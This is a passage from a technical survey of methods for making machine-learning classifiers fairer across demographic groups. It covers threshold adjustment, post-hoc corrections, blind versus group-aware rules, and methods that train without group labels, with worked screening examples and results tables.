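With the group-specific thresholds that Hardt and colleagues proposed, the hospital in the screening example would keep group A's threshold and lower group B's until the model flags 32 of the 40 sick patients in group B. Suppose this raises the number of false alarms among group B's 160 healthy patients from 16 to 32.

| | Group A | Group B, old threshold | Group B, new threshold |
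|---|---|---|---|
| Sick and flagged | 128 of 160 | 24 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Healthy and flagged | 64 of 640 | 16 of 160 | 32 of 160 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The hospital finds eight more sick patients but also raises 16 more false alarms. Equal opportunity now holds because sensitivity is 80% in both groups, but equalized odds does not, because a healthy patient in group B is twice as likely to receive a false alarm as one in group A. Lowering the threshold for group A would raise its false-positive rate to 20%, but it would also raise its sensitivity and create a new gap in sensitivity between the groups.

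Randomisation can close the gap in false alarms without changing sensitivity. Suppose the hospital randomly cancels one in 35 of the flags in group A and randomly flags four in 35 of the group's unflagged patients. About four sick patients lose their flags and about four other sick patients gain one, so on average the system still flags 128 of the 160. False alarms rise from 64 to an average of 128 out of 640, or 20%. Both rates now match those in group B, so equalized odds holds.

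Hardt and colleagues describe a more orderly version for models that output a score. It uses two thresholds for group A. The system flags every patient above the higher threshold and no patient below the lower one, and chooses at random whether to flag those in between.

In this example, randomisation levels down. It gives 64 more healthy people in group A a false alarm without finding any more illness, and it leaves to chance whether some sick patients get a flag. Hardt and colleagues accept that the worst-served group limits what equalized odds can achieve, and they see this as an incentive to build models that work well for everyone. That may persuade a company that can collect better data, but it does little to help a hospital that has to use the model it has. If the hospital settles for equal opportunity, two fixed thresholds are enough.

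The hospital can use this method on a model it bought, because it does not need the original training data or access to the inside of the model. But when a score falls between the two groups' thresholds, the system flags a patient in group B and does not flag one in group A. It needs the patient's group label to decide such a case, and neither the score nor the model's other inputs can replace that label. Training a separate model for each group, which a later section covers, also makes the label necessary at the time of decision. However, Hardt and colleagues prove that adjusting an ideal predictor's scores separately for each group is the most accurate way to meet equalized odds, as the next section discusses.

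### Correcting a finished model without the attribute

According to Țifrea and colleagues, all earlier methods that correct a finished model's outputs apply a different transformation to each group, and therefore need group labels at deployment. Their framework, FRAPPÉ, adds a correction that depends on the person's other features:

corrected score(x) = original score(x) + T(x).

The developer keeps the original model fixed and trains only T, which can be as simple as a linear formula. Training T minimises

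average difference between corrected and original scores + λ · gap between groups.

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the original ones, and requires neither outcomes nor group labels. The second is the same kind of penalty that developers use during training, and requires group labels. Once the developer has learned T, the hospital can compute the correction from a new patient's features alone. Țifrea and colleagues prove that, for a class of simple models that includes linear and logistic regression, this procedure has the same solution as training with the penalty from the start.

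The FRAPPÉ paper compares its method with FairProjection, a strong earlier method that transforms each group's scores separately. On four datasets, FRAPPÉ's average gap in true-positive and false-positive rates was 32% to 53% smaller, with an increase in prediction error of no more than 2%. FRAPPÉ was also much faster than retraining. On the census income data, it produced a range of trade-offs between fairness and error in 11.7 minutes, including the time to train the original model. MinDiff, which applies the same penalty during training, took 85.4 minutes.

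Another experiment on the same data kept the group labels of only 0.1% of the training cases, fewer than 50 people. MinDiff then did no better than a crude baseline that gives some people the favourable outcome at random. FRAPPÉ reached similarly small gaps with a much lower prediction error, seemingly because it learns prediction and fairness separately. A model that learns both together can fit the few labelled people too closely, and stopping its training early to prevent this makes its predictions worse. FRAPPÉ's original model has already learned to predict from all the data before the fairness correction is trained.

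The correction still depends on information about groups. On the census data, T correlated strongly with gender, and also with features such as marital status and relationship, whose possible values include "husband" and "wife". With FRAPPÉ, the hospital does not have to ask for the attribute, but people who object to treating groups differently may also object to doing so through proxies. The experiments used only tables of features, such as age and education, so they do not show whether a small added correction would work for a model that reads X-rays.

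### Labels for tuning and checking

Nearly all these methods have settings that control the strength of the correction, such as ε, λ, α or the point at which training stops. A developer who chooses between the resulting models by average performance may keep a less fair one, as with the two screening models compared earlier. Among the three group DRO models for hair colour, that developer would keep the one with 41.1% accuracy in the worst-served subgroup, even though another reached 88.3%.

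FRAPPÉ's result with 0.1% of the labels has a similar limit. Țifrea and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point by prediction error alone, which requires no group labels. But they trained models with many values of λ and reported the error and the gap for each. A hospital would have to measure the gap to choose one of these models, and fewer than 50 labelled people are far too few to measure it precisely.

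This check should use people who were not in the training data. When MinDiff had only 0.1% of the labels, the gap among the labelled training cases almost disappeared while the gap among new people kept growing. A developer who checked only the training data would have wrongly concluded that the correction had worked.

The table below shows at which stage each method needs group labels. In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues described achieving fairness without any group labels in training as an open problem. A later section covers attempts to solve it.

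| Method | To learn the correction | To choose settings | For each new person | To check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Yes | Only to compare candidate models | No | Yes |
| Constraints and penalties | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Yes | Only if the attribute is an input, as it usually is | Yes |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group-specific thresholds | Yes, without retraining the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
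| FRAPPÉ | Yes, but possibly for few people | Yes | No | Yes |

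## What is lost if the attribute is used in training but not at deployment?

Reweighing, constraints, group DRO and FRAPPÉ all let a developer use group labels in training and deploy a model that does not need them. Many designers and some lawyers prefer this compromise. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call such methods disparate learning processes. They argue that the resulting model either still treats the groups differently, by inferring group membership, or makes worse decisions than a model that uses group labels directly.

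### The most accurate way to reach parity

Their argument concerns demographic parity. Suppose an employer wants to hire the same share of men and women while making as many correct decisions as possible, which means hiring qualified applicants and rejecting unqualified ones. Let p be the probability that an applicant is qualified, given the applicant's features and group. Hiring the applicant is correct with probability p and rejecting the applicant is correct with probability 1 − p, so hiring adds 2p − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions. Whatever share of women the employer hires, it does best by choosing the women with the highest p, and the same goes for men. The most accurate rule is therefore to hire when

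P(Y = 1 | x, g) ≥ t_g,

where x stands for the applicant's features, g for the group, and t_g for a threshold that depends only on the group.

Any other rule with the same hiring rates can be improved. If it hires a woman with p = 0.6 and rejects one with p = 0.7, swapping those two decisions leaves the hiring rate for women unchanged and adds 0.2 to the expected number of correct decisions. A blind rule with the same hiring rates is therefore less accurate than the group-aware rule unless it makes the same decisions. Lipton and colleagues prove this for limits on either the difference or the ratio between two groups' rates of positive decisions.

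They note that their results do not directly cover equal opportunity. Hardt and colleagues' theorem on equalized odds, mentioned in the previous section, is similar in that its ideal predictor receives the group as well as the other features. The size of the loss depends on how much the other features reveal about the group, and these results do not determine it.

### The best blind rule

A blind model cannot apply a threshold for each group, but it can respond to features that indicate the group. Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, derive the most accurate blind rule for several measures of fairness. For demographic parity between two equally large groups, it accepts a person when

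P(Y = 1 | x) > 1/2 + λ · [P(G = A | x) − P(G = B | x)].

λ sets the strength of the correction and is positive if group A would have the higher acceptance rate without it. If the features fully determine the group, the bracket equals 1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B. The rule then has a threshold of 1/2 + λ for group A and 1/2 − λ for group B, and makes the same decisions as the best group-aware rule. Song and colleagues also treat the group-aware problem as a special case of the blind one, in which every group probability is 0 or 1.

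If the features reveal the group only partly, the correction becomes uneven. With λ = 0.1 and known groups, the threshold is 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. An applicant whose features imply only a 60% chance of belonging to group A faces a threshold of 0.52, barely above the uncorrected 0.5. To raise that threshold to 0.6, the developer would have to increase λ to 0.5. But then an applicant with a 95% chance of belonging to group A would need a 95% probability of being qualified, while one with a 95% chance of belonging to group B would need only 5%. A member of group B whose features resemble those of group A would face the higher threshold.

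Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, show how severe this can become under equal opportunity. The correction λ stays below a fixed bound when the model receives the group, however small a gap the developer allows, but when the model does not receive it, in some populations λ grows in inverse proportion to the allowed gap, so halving the gap doubles λ. In one simulated population, the error rate of the best possible blind model rose from 21.7% to 26.3% as the allowed gap in true-positive rates fell from 20 percentage points to 8.

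A developer with limited data does worse than this ideal, partly because they make mistakes in estimating people's groups, which a large λ magnifies. More data narrows this gap, but not the gap between the best blind rule and the best group-aware one. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (2026) analyses an extreme case, in which a blind system has no information about a user when it chooses what to recommend. If the best selection overall is not the best for some group, the system's total loss relative to a group-aware system keeps growing in proportion to the number of users, however much it learns about the population.

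### Hair length and hiring

Lipton and colleagues illustrated the effect of partial information with simulated hiring records for 2,000 candidates. Men had about 11 years of work experience on average and women about 5. Past hiring had depended on experience alone. A candidate with 10.2 years had a 50% chance of being hired, and one more year raised the chance to 92%. The records also included hair length, and women had longer hair on average.

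They trained a model on 70% of the records, using a method by Zafar and colleagues that reduces the correlation between sex and the model's output. On the remaining candidates, the model hired women at 105% of the rate for men, which is close to demographic parity. It achieved this by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience, whom the employer would previously have hired, and accepted several long-haired men whom the employer would have rejected for having too little experience.

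An employer who used each candidate's sex could instead hire the more experienced half of each group, meaning women with at least about 5 years of experience and men with at least about 11. This also reaches parity, and every woman with 12 years gets the job. But it openly holds men to a higher standard, and a man with 10 years who loses out to a woman with 6 may well object.

Few employers would knowingly use hair length as an input to a model. But Lipton and colleagues point out that methods of this kind give developers an incentive to add features that predict the group, even ones unrelated to the outcome, because those features make parity easier to reach.

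Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that the problem does not depend on the training method. Their result covers blind models that predict a number, such as a salary, and satisfy demographic parity. It assumes that the best uncorrected predictions violate parity and that no one's group can be determined with certainty from their features. Any such model must reverse the uncorrected order of some people within the same group, or give equal predictions to people whose uncorrected predictions differed.

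To see why, suppose that the model kept everyone in the order of their uncorrected predictions. Parity gives both groups the same distribution of corrected predictions, so a given corrected prediction corresponds to the same rank in each group. Because the model keeps the order, it also corresponds to a single uncorrected prediction in each group. People with any given set of features occur in both groups and have the same uncorrected prediction, so that single prediction must be the same in both groups. The uncorrected predictions would then already have satisfied parity, which contradicts the assumption.

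A model that uses the attribute at deployment can satisfy parity while preserving the ranking of people within each group, and the most accurate model of this kind that satisfies parity does so. Divol and Gaucher warn that a correction that doesn't use the attribute at deployment may disadvantage highly qualified members of a protected group.

### Tests on real data

Lipton and colleagues also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. Faculty reviewers had approved men and women at nearly the same rate, so the researchers simulated past discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.59).

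Without correction, the model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. Zafar and colleagues' method raised this to 77.6%, the highest it could reach. In the test set, it changed 43 decisions from admission to rejection, including those of five women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. Separate thresholds for men and women reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and close to 100% with a loss of accuracy of less than 1%. Knowing each applicant's gender therefore gained very little at the level of parity that Zafar and colleagues' method could reach, but it made much higher parity possible.

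The researchers then repeated the comparison on five public datasets. In the table below, the ratio is the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's, so 100% means demographic parity.

| Dataset and attribute | Ordinary training: accuracy | Ordinary training: ratio | Blind correction: accuracy | Blind correction: ratio | Group thresholds at the blind model's accuracy: ratio |
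|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (sex) | 85% | 31% | 85% | 29% | 53% |
| Bank marketing (marital status) | 89% | 82% | 89% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default (sex) | 82% | 88% | 74% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee attrition (marital status) | 87% | 65% | 86% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer attrition (marital status) | 80% | 49% | 79% | 84% | 100% |

The table probably overstates what is lost when the correction is blind to the attribute at deployment. On the credit data, the blind correction reduced both accuracy and the ratio, which the best blind rule would not do. Lipton and colleagues say the method falls short of full parity because of the approximation it uses during training. On the marketing data, both approaches reached parity, which suggests that a better blind method might close part of the gap.

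Comparing the same method with and without the attribute at deployment isolates the loss better. Yang, Huang and Chang did this on the census income data and on COMPAS, a smaller US dataset on reoffending. All the fairness methods they tested lost more on COMPAS when they could not use the attribute. They suggest that the smaller dataset made it harder to estimate the probabilities of both the outcome and group membership.

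### Networks that recover the attribute

When the features reveal the group, a blind model can avoid most of the loss by using that information. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) examined whether neural networks do this. The researchers trained networks to predict attributes such as "smiling" or "attractive", using only photographs of celebrities as input and a penalty for violating demographic parity. They tried twelve penalty strengths for each of 72 combinations of a target and a protected attribute. They then tested how well a linear model could predict the protected attribute from each network's last layer, the numbers from which the network computes its output.

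In 71 of the 72 combinations, a stronger penalty tended to make the protected attribute easier to predict, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the target was "attractive" and the protected attribute was gender, the networks became better at separating men from women as their decisions became more equal, and the accuracy of predicting gender rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

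This does not prove that the networks used gender in their decisions. To test that, Lohaus and colleagues built a network with two outputs, one for the target, f(x), and one for the protected attribute, g(x). They combined these into a single score:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁ · g(x) + a₂.

With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, this openly group-dependent score matched a penalised network's decisions about as closely as a second penalised network trained from a different random starting point did. The researchers then replaced each person's gender score with a typical score for the other gender. For the fairest networks predicting "attractive", this changed up to 30% of decisions, while retraining alone changed about 7%. When the penalty had reduced the gap only slightly, as in one test on smiling, few decisions changed.

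The result concerns a close imitation of the network, so it cannot establish that a particular person received a different decision because of gender. Lohaus and colleagues also say that the result holds for only some methods and datasets. They do not expect it for methods that try to remove information about the group from a network's internal representation. Those methods usually lose more accuracy.

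The combined score also gives an estimate of how much accuracy is lost by not using the attribute at deployment when the group is easy to infer from the input. On all eight reported tasks, with the gap reduced by 80%, the score's accuracy was within 0.8 percentage points of that achieved with thresholds based on the true group labels. The ordinary penalty failed to reach that reduction on seven of the eight. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, extends the two-output method to measures other than demographic parity.

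The loss from withholding the attribute is therefore smallest where withholding it least changes how the model treats people. Gichoya and colleagues found that race is easy to predict from X-rays, so a model that reads them might lose little, but it might also reach parity by sorting patients by apparent race. A model with a few features that only weakly predict the attribute has less opportunity to sort people by it and would generally lose more.

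Divol and Gaucher show that the most accurate blind predictor under demographic parity depends only on the uncorrected prediction and an estimate of the person's group. Anyone who objects to sorting people by proxy, as FRAPPÉ's correction does, would therefore have to object to this predictor too.

### Reasons to accept the loss

The theorem favouring group-specific thresholds assumes complete knowledge of the population, as Lipton and colleagues acknowledge. A developer has to estimate P(Y = 1 | x, g), and for a small group the estimate may rest on few cases. If the estimate is poor enough, a group-aware rule can do worse than a blind one that learns from all groups together. The COMPAS results show that scarce data can also hurt blind models, which have to estimate group membership as well.

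The theorem also assumes that each new person's label is correct. A hospital that records a patient's group wrongly will apply the wrong threshold, which cannot happen with a blind model. Errors in the training data can affect both. *FairSplit* (2026) tests a method that uses group labels only in training, on photographs of celebrities. Ordinary training left a gap in positive decisions of 52.8 percentage points, and the method reduced it substantially with most of the labels intact:

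| Damage to the training labels | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| 10% missing | 21.8 points |
| 30% missing | 28.0 points |
| 10% wrong | 28.3 points |

When 30% of the labels were wrong, the improvement disappeared. Developers may therefore do better to leave out doubtful labels than to use every label.

Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) show in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that a model can use an unreliable group label at deployment by treating it as one more feature and relying on it only as far as it is informative. The resulting rule lies between the blind and group-aware rules. They also warn that guessing each person's group and then applying a group-aware correction as if the guess were true generally fails to achieve parity.

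Another reply is that accuracy under parity is not all that matters. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, give the example of a judge who refuses parole to every defendant. The judge treats all groups equally but still wrongs the defendants who deserved parole. They argue that parity measures also ignore how a disparity arose and who is responsible for correcting it. A threshold that is optimal under such a measure may therefore be the wrong remedy.

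Accuracy may be misleading when the outcomes in the data reflect past discrimination, as in the example of the bank's loan decisions. This weakens the argument from the theorem, but the objection to the blind correction in the hiring example still stands, because the model penalised short-haired women for something irrelevant to the job, whatever its overall accuracy.

Some lawyers prefer blind models because US law on disparate treatment restricts treating people differently by race or sex (a later section covers the statutes). Lohaus and colleagues describe the range of legal opinion. In the law review article *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll and colleagues argue that using the attribute during training is less likely to count as disparate treatment than adjusting scores by group afterwards. They call building nondiscrimination into the initial design "the safest path that decision makers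 can take". Bent disagrees, arguing that combining racial data with a fairness constraint shows an intention to treat races differently, even if it happens only in training. Hellman argues that using protected attributes at the moment of decision can sometimes be lawful.

Lohaus and colleagues take a position between Kroll's and Bent's. They read Kroll's argument as depending on not knowing how an opaque model reaches parity, so evidence that a particular model adjusts scores by apparent gender would weaken it. They think the answer depends on the system and the data. One possible defence of such adjustments is that disparate treatment involves people in similar situations. If a model learned its original scores from biased decisions, two people with the same score may not be in similar situations, and changing one of their scores need not count as discrimination.

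## Can a model be made fairer with no group labels at all?

All the corrections described so far use group labels for at least some people. Other researchers train models without any. If a model serves a group badly, members of that group will be over-represented among the people for whom it makes large errors. A developer can therefore try to help the group by reducing large errors, without knowing who belongs to it.

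This approach limits which kinds of fairness a developer can aim for. Suppose the hospital in the screening example trains a model on 1,000 records that contain no group labels. Training produces the same model whether the hospital is worried about women or about Black patients, because the records are the same. The model would have to make the same decision for everyone to guarantee demographic parity for any group the hospital might name later. It would have to treat all sick patients alike and all healthy patients alike to guarantee equalized odds, and only a perfect model or a useless one does that. The survey by Wang and colleagues also classifies both measures as dependent on explicit demographic data.

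Worst-group performance is a more realistic aim, because a developer can limit the average error of every sufficiently large group at once.

### Limiting the error of every large group

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) considers services such as speech recognition, which companies retrain on their own users' data. Speakers with a minority accent get worse results, so more of them stop using the service, and the next model has even less data about them. The company usually does not know who these speakers are. The researchers assume only that every group makes up at least a minimum share α of users.

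Their method is a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). It minimises the highest average loss that any reweighting of the data could produce, within a limit r:

minimise over θ the maximum of E_Q[loss(θ)] over all Q with D(Q, P) ≤ r, where r = (1/α − 1)².

P is the distribution of the data, Q is a reweighted version of it, and D is the chi-squared divergence, the average over P of (Q/P − 1)². In the screening example, group B makes up 20% of patients. If α is 20%, r is 16. Giving group B's patients five times their normal weight and everyone else a weight of zero makes D = 0.2 × 4² + 0.8 × 1² = 4, which is within the limit of 16. The average loss under these weights is group B's average loss, so the maximum must be at least that high. The same is true for any other group with at least 20% of the patients, so lowering the maximum lowers an upper bound on the average loss of every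 such group. Group DRO, by contrast, takes the maximum over groups that the developer has named and labelled.

Nobody has to try every possible Q, because the maximum equals

min over η of { C · √(E_P[max(loss − η, 0)²]) + η },

where C is a constant that grows as α shrinks. In this dual form, people whose loss is below η have no influence on training. If η is 0.5, a person with a loss of 1.5 counts twice as much as a person with a loss of 1, and a person with a loss of 0.4 does not count at all.

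The researchers tested distributionally robust optimization (DRO) on an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They collected feedback from 1,000 online workers and used it to simulate how the number of users would change over time. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. The figures for the majority fell slightly.

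The ceiling can be far above the loss of any real group. The first screening model makes 128 mistakes on 1,000 patients, including both missed cases and false alarms. The worst possible "group" of 200 patients would contain all 128 misclassified patients and 72 others, so its error rate would be 64%. The actual error rate in group B is 16%, and 96 of the 128 mistakes are in group A. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that the minorities implied by their method may differ from the demographic groups known to face bias. They call the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions about loans, crime or admissions.

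### Raising the weight of likely mistakes

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, tried to avoid focusing on isolated errors. They train two models in alternation. One predicts the outcome, and the other, the adversary, sets a weight λ for each training case so as to make the weighted loss as large as possible:

min over θ, max over φ of Σ λ_φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) · loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

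The adversary computes each weight from the person's features x and recorded outcome y. In the experiments it was a linear model, so it could not raise the weight of one odd case without also raising the weights of similar cases. It needs no group labels, unlike the adversary in ordinary adversarial training.

The method can help a group only if x and y carry information about who belongs to that group. It therefore depends on redundant encoding, which also undermines fairness through unawareness.

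The researchers chose all settings by overall AUC and used group labels only for the final evaluation. The table gives the AUC for the worst-served group, defined by race or sex.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Hashimoto's method | Adversarial reweighting | Weighting by recorded group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 | 0.876 |
| Law school admission | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 | 0.772 |
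| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 | 0.679 |

The last column shows a method that gives members of smaller groups a higher weight, whether or not the model makes mistakes about them. Adversarial reweighting did better than this method on two datasets without using the group labels, but on COMPAS it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Lahoti and colleagues point out that a linear model could identify race from x and y with 90% accuracy on the income data and 94% on the law school data, but only 61% on COMPAS. They also suspect that errors in the recorded outcomes of COMPAS contributed to the weaker result there.

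Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues proposed a simpler procedure in *Just Train Twice* (2021). The developer trains a model briefly, lists the training cases it gets wrong, and trains a second model on data in which those cases appear many times. The researchers tested this on the same hair-colour task as group DRO, where blond men are the rare subgroup.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst-served subgroup |
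|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO, with group labels in training | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The list of mistakes included about 95% of the blond men in the training data, but they made up only 9% of it. On average across four datasets, the procedure closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO.

However, the researchers used a validation set with group labels to decide how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it got wrong. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, accuracy in the worst-served subgroup fell from 81.1% to 40.6%. It fell similarly for two other methods that train without group labels. The validation set can be small, since 993 labelled photographs were enough for the hair-colour task. Just Train Twice therefore still needs group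 labels, though far fewer than group DRO.

### Choosing a model without labels

Yang and colleagues tested how much of such gains remains when a developer has no group labels for either training or validation. Across their 12 datasets, the average worst-group accuracy was 60.1% for Just Train Twice and 59.9% for ordinary training. The best methods reached about 66% by training a network in the ordinary way and then retraining only its final part on data balanced between outcomes rather than groups.

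These results depended on a way of choosing models without group labels. The developer measures each model's accuracy separately for each outcome, such as sick and healthy, and takes the lowest of these figures, which Yang and colleagues call worst-class accuracy. The developer then keeps the model that scores highest on this measure. Yang and colleagues compared several rules for deciding when to stop training with an ideal rule that always picks the model with the best worst-group accuracy. Across six datasets, stopping by worst-class accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that was on average 1.8 percentage points below the ideal rule's, compared with 15.0 points below for stopping by overall accuracy. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the gaps were 0.4 and 30.9 points.

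Choosing a model by its worst-class accuracy works well when failures on a group coincide with failures on one outcome, but it can fail otherwise. Of the two screening models compared earlier, the first has a worst-class accuracy of 76% and the second at most 75%. A hospital using this rule would therefore keep the first, even though the second works better for group B.

How much the training methods help also depends on the kind of problem. They helped when an attribute was misleadingly correlated with the outcome or when one outcome was rare, but they helped little when the only problem was that some groups were rare. On CheXpert, where both some groups and one outcome are rare, the best method raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8%. On MIMIC-CXR, another collection of chest X-rays, rare groups are the main problem. Ordinary training reached 68.6% there, and no other method exceeded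 68.7%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, took a different approach with a method called VFair. If everyone has about the same loss, every group will too, so they

minimise the standard deviation of the losses, subject to average loss ≤ δ.

The limit δ prevents a model from equalising losses by making everyone's predictions worse. VFair worked when the model predicted a number. On the COMPAS data, set up as this kind of task, it reduced the largest gap between groups in mean squared error from 0.025 to 0.009 with almost no change in the overall error. It usually improved classification accuracy only a little, because changing a person's loss does not affect accuracy unless the prediction crosses the threshold between yes and no.

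The VFair experiments also retested the older methods. On two datasets, Hashimoto's method produced a model that predicted about 0.5 for everyone, an extreme case of levelling down. Adversarial reweighting gave nearly the same results as ordinary training.

### Learning the groups together with the models

*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* divides people into groups of its own. A small neural network assigns each person to one of K groups on the basis of their features, and each group has its own prediction model. Training adjusts the assignment and the models together. The aim is to satisfy two conditions, which the researchers adapted from earlier work on groups defined by recorded attributes:

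- Rationality: R_k(h_k) ≤ R_k(h₀) for every group k.
- Envy-freeness: R_k(h_k) ≤ R_k(h_j) for every pair of groups k and j.

R_k is the error rate in group k, h_k is that group's model, and h₀ is a single model trained on everyone. The conditions mean that no group would have a lower error rate with the shared model or with another group's model. The method maximises the average margin by which the groups satisfy them:

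(1/K) Σ_k { [R_k(h₀) − R_k(h_k)] + (1/K) Σ_j [R_k(h_j) − R_k(h_k)] }.

Error rates change in jumps as predictions cross a threshold, so training uses a smooth approximation of them. Training also penalizes groups of very unequal size, because the network otherwise tended to put most people in one group.

Cai, Khalili and Zhang removed the sensitive attribute from the data and tested the method with two learned groups. They compared it with a single model for everyone and with a separate model for each group defined by the recorded attribute. The table shows accuracy on four of their five datasets.

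| Dataset and recorded attribute | One model for everyone | Models by recorded attribute | Models by learned group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (race) | 81.3% | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| Violent reoffending (race) | 81.4% | 79.9% | 81.9% |
| German credit (sex) | 70.7% | 65.9% | 74.2% |
| Bank marketing (age) | 88.9% | 88.8% | 90.2% |

The learned groups were better for prediction than the recorded ones, but the experiments do not establish that fairness caused the gain. All the prediction models were logistic regressions, which can only draw a straight boundary between yes and no. A neural network that switches between two of them can draw a more complicated boundary. The researchers did not test one neural network for everyone, which might have improved prediction as much. They also tried separate models for groups formed by k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar people. The accuracy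 of these models was within 1.3 percentage points of the new method's on all five datasets and slightly higher on one.

The main fairness score is the share of people whose assigned model does at least as well for them as every alternative. The new method scored between 87% and 98%. This score is hard to interpret because a system whose models were all identical would score 100%.

The promise of "no harm" also covers only the learned groups. Suppose one of them contains 500 people, 50 of whom are Black, and its own model reduces mistakes from 50 to 40. The group is better off overall, but without race labels no one could tell if mistakes about its Black members had risen from 5 to 10 while mistakes about the others fell from 45 to 30.

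The researchers examined who was in the learned groups for one dataset, on reoffending. Non-white men under 45 were especially common in one group, and non-white women aged 25 to 45 in the other. When the researchers formed groups by hand along these lines, accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 62.0% for groups based on race alone and 64.7% for the learned groups. Race, sex and age therefore explain only part of the gain.

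They also prove that the learned groups can satisfy the two conditions at least as well as groups based on the sensitive attribute, if the network can reproduce the attribute from people's other features. None of their datasets was medical. A later section covers a medical method that instead uses a recorded attribute to choose between models.

### Balancing clusters of medical images

Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, apply a similar idea to medical images. Their method, label-free hidden-cohort fairness, has two steps. In the first, a trained network turns each image into a list of numbers that describes its appearance, and a clustering algorithm groups images with similar numbers. A standard statistical criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises extra clusters, sets how many there are. In the second step, the developer treats the clusters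 as if they were demographic groups and applies an existing fairness method to them. For example, training can minimise

average loss + λ · (average loss in the worst-served cluster).

One advantage of using clusters is that their number does not grow when a hospital wants to consider another attribute. By contrast, dividing patients by sex and four age bands already creates eight groups, some of them very small.

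The researchers also built a benchmark, HIDFairBench, from three public collections: 9,948 photographs of skin lesions, 5,152 mammograms, and a set of skin photographs labelled by skin type. Models have to tell malignant from benign lesions, or detect whether cancer is present. The benchmark measures performance by sex, age, skin type, and combinations of sex and age. The researchers trained six existing methods twice, once with recorded demographics and once with clusters.

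FairDi was the best of the six. It trains an expert model for each group, then trains a single model to imitate them all. The table shows its results, averaged over all demographic groupings.

| Training | Overall AUC | Worst-group AUC | Gap between best- and worst-served groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.878 | 0.821 | 0.105 |
| FairDi with recorded demographics | 0.901 | 0.851 | 0.082 |
| FairDi with clusters | 0.905 | 0.869 | 0.067 |

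With FairDi, clusters improved worst-group AUC more than demographic labels did, even though the evaluation was by demographic group. FairDi with demographic labels raised worst-group AUC by 0.030 over ordinary training, and switching to clusters added another 0.018, so most of the improvement came from FairDi itself. The switch mattered less for the other five methods, raising worst-group AUC by 0.004 to 0.012 for four of them and lowering it by less than 0.001 for the fifth, whose gap between groups widened from 0.095 to 0.106.

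Masroor and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If a demographic group consists of whole clusters, its average loss is an average of those clusters' losses, so it cannot exceed the loss of the cluster with the highest loss. Lowering that cluster's loss therefore limits the loss of every such group.

The clusters in the experiments did not meet this condition. On the lesion photographs, all seven clusters contained both men and women, and both younger and older patients. Masroor and colleagues describe the match between clusters and demographic groups as weak. If a cluster is half men and half women and the model is wrong on 10% of the cluster's images, the error rate could be 0% for men and 20% for women. The guarantee therefore does not apply, and only the measured results support the method.

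In a test on the lesion photographs, clustering by both appearance and demographics gave worse results on nearly every measure than clustering by appearance alone.

### Disadvantaged groups, hard cases and wrong records

All these methods take errors as a sign of unfair treatment, but errors also occur because some cases are hard for any model and some records are wrong. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that the "least advantaged group" in a classification task may consist mainly of misclassified cases, so improving results for that group may not help communities that are actually disadvantaged.

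Wrong records are especially harmful when they affect one group more than others. Suppose, as in the reweighing example, that doctors recorded 20 of the 40 sick patients in group B as healthy. If the first model correctly flagged some of these patients, its predictions would be counted as mistakes. Just Train Twice would then repeat those patients' records in training, still labelled "healthy", making the second model more likely to miss such patients.

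Lahoti and colleagues tested the effect of random errors by changing some of the recorded outcomes in the income data and measuring the AUC for women. The AUC fell for both their method and Hashimoto's as the share of wrong records grew. For Hashimoto's, it fell sharply once that share exceeded 20%, the minimum group size they had set for it. By then there were enough wrong records to count as a group.

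Hard cases can look like unfairness in the medical clusters too. Masroor and colleagues measured an ordinarily trained model's Brier score in each cluster. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The scores were worst in clusters with many malignant lesions, which the researchers interpret as the model being less reliable on severe cases. But the Brier score also depends on how common the disease is. If a share p of lesions is malignant, predicting p for every image gives a score of p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half.

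| Cluster | Malignant | Score from predicting the cluster's average | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
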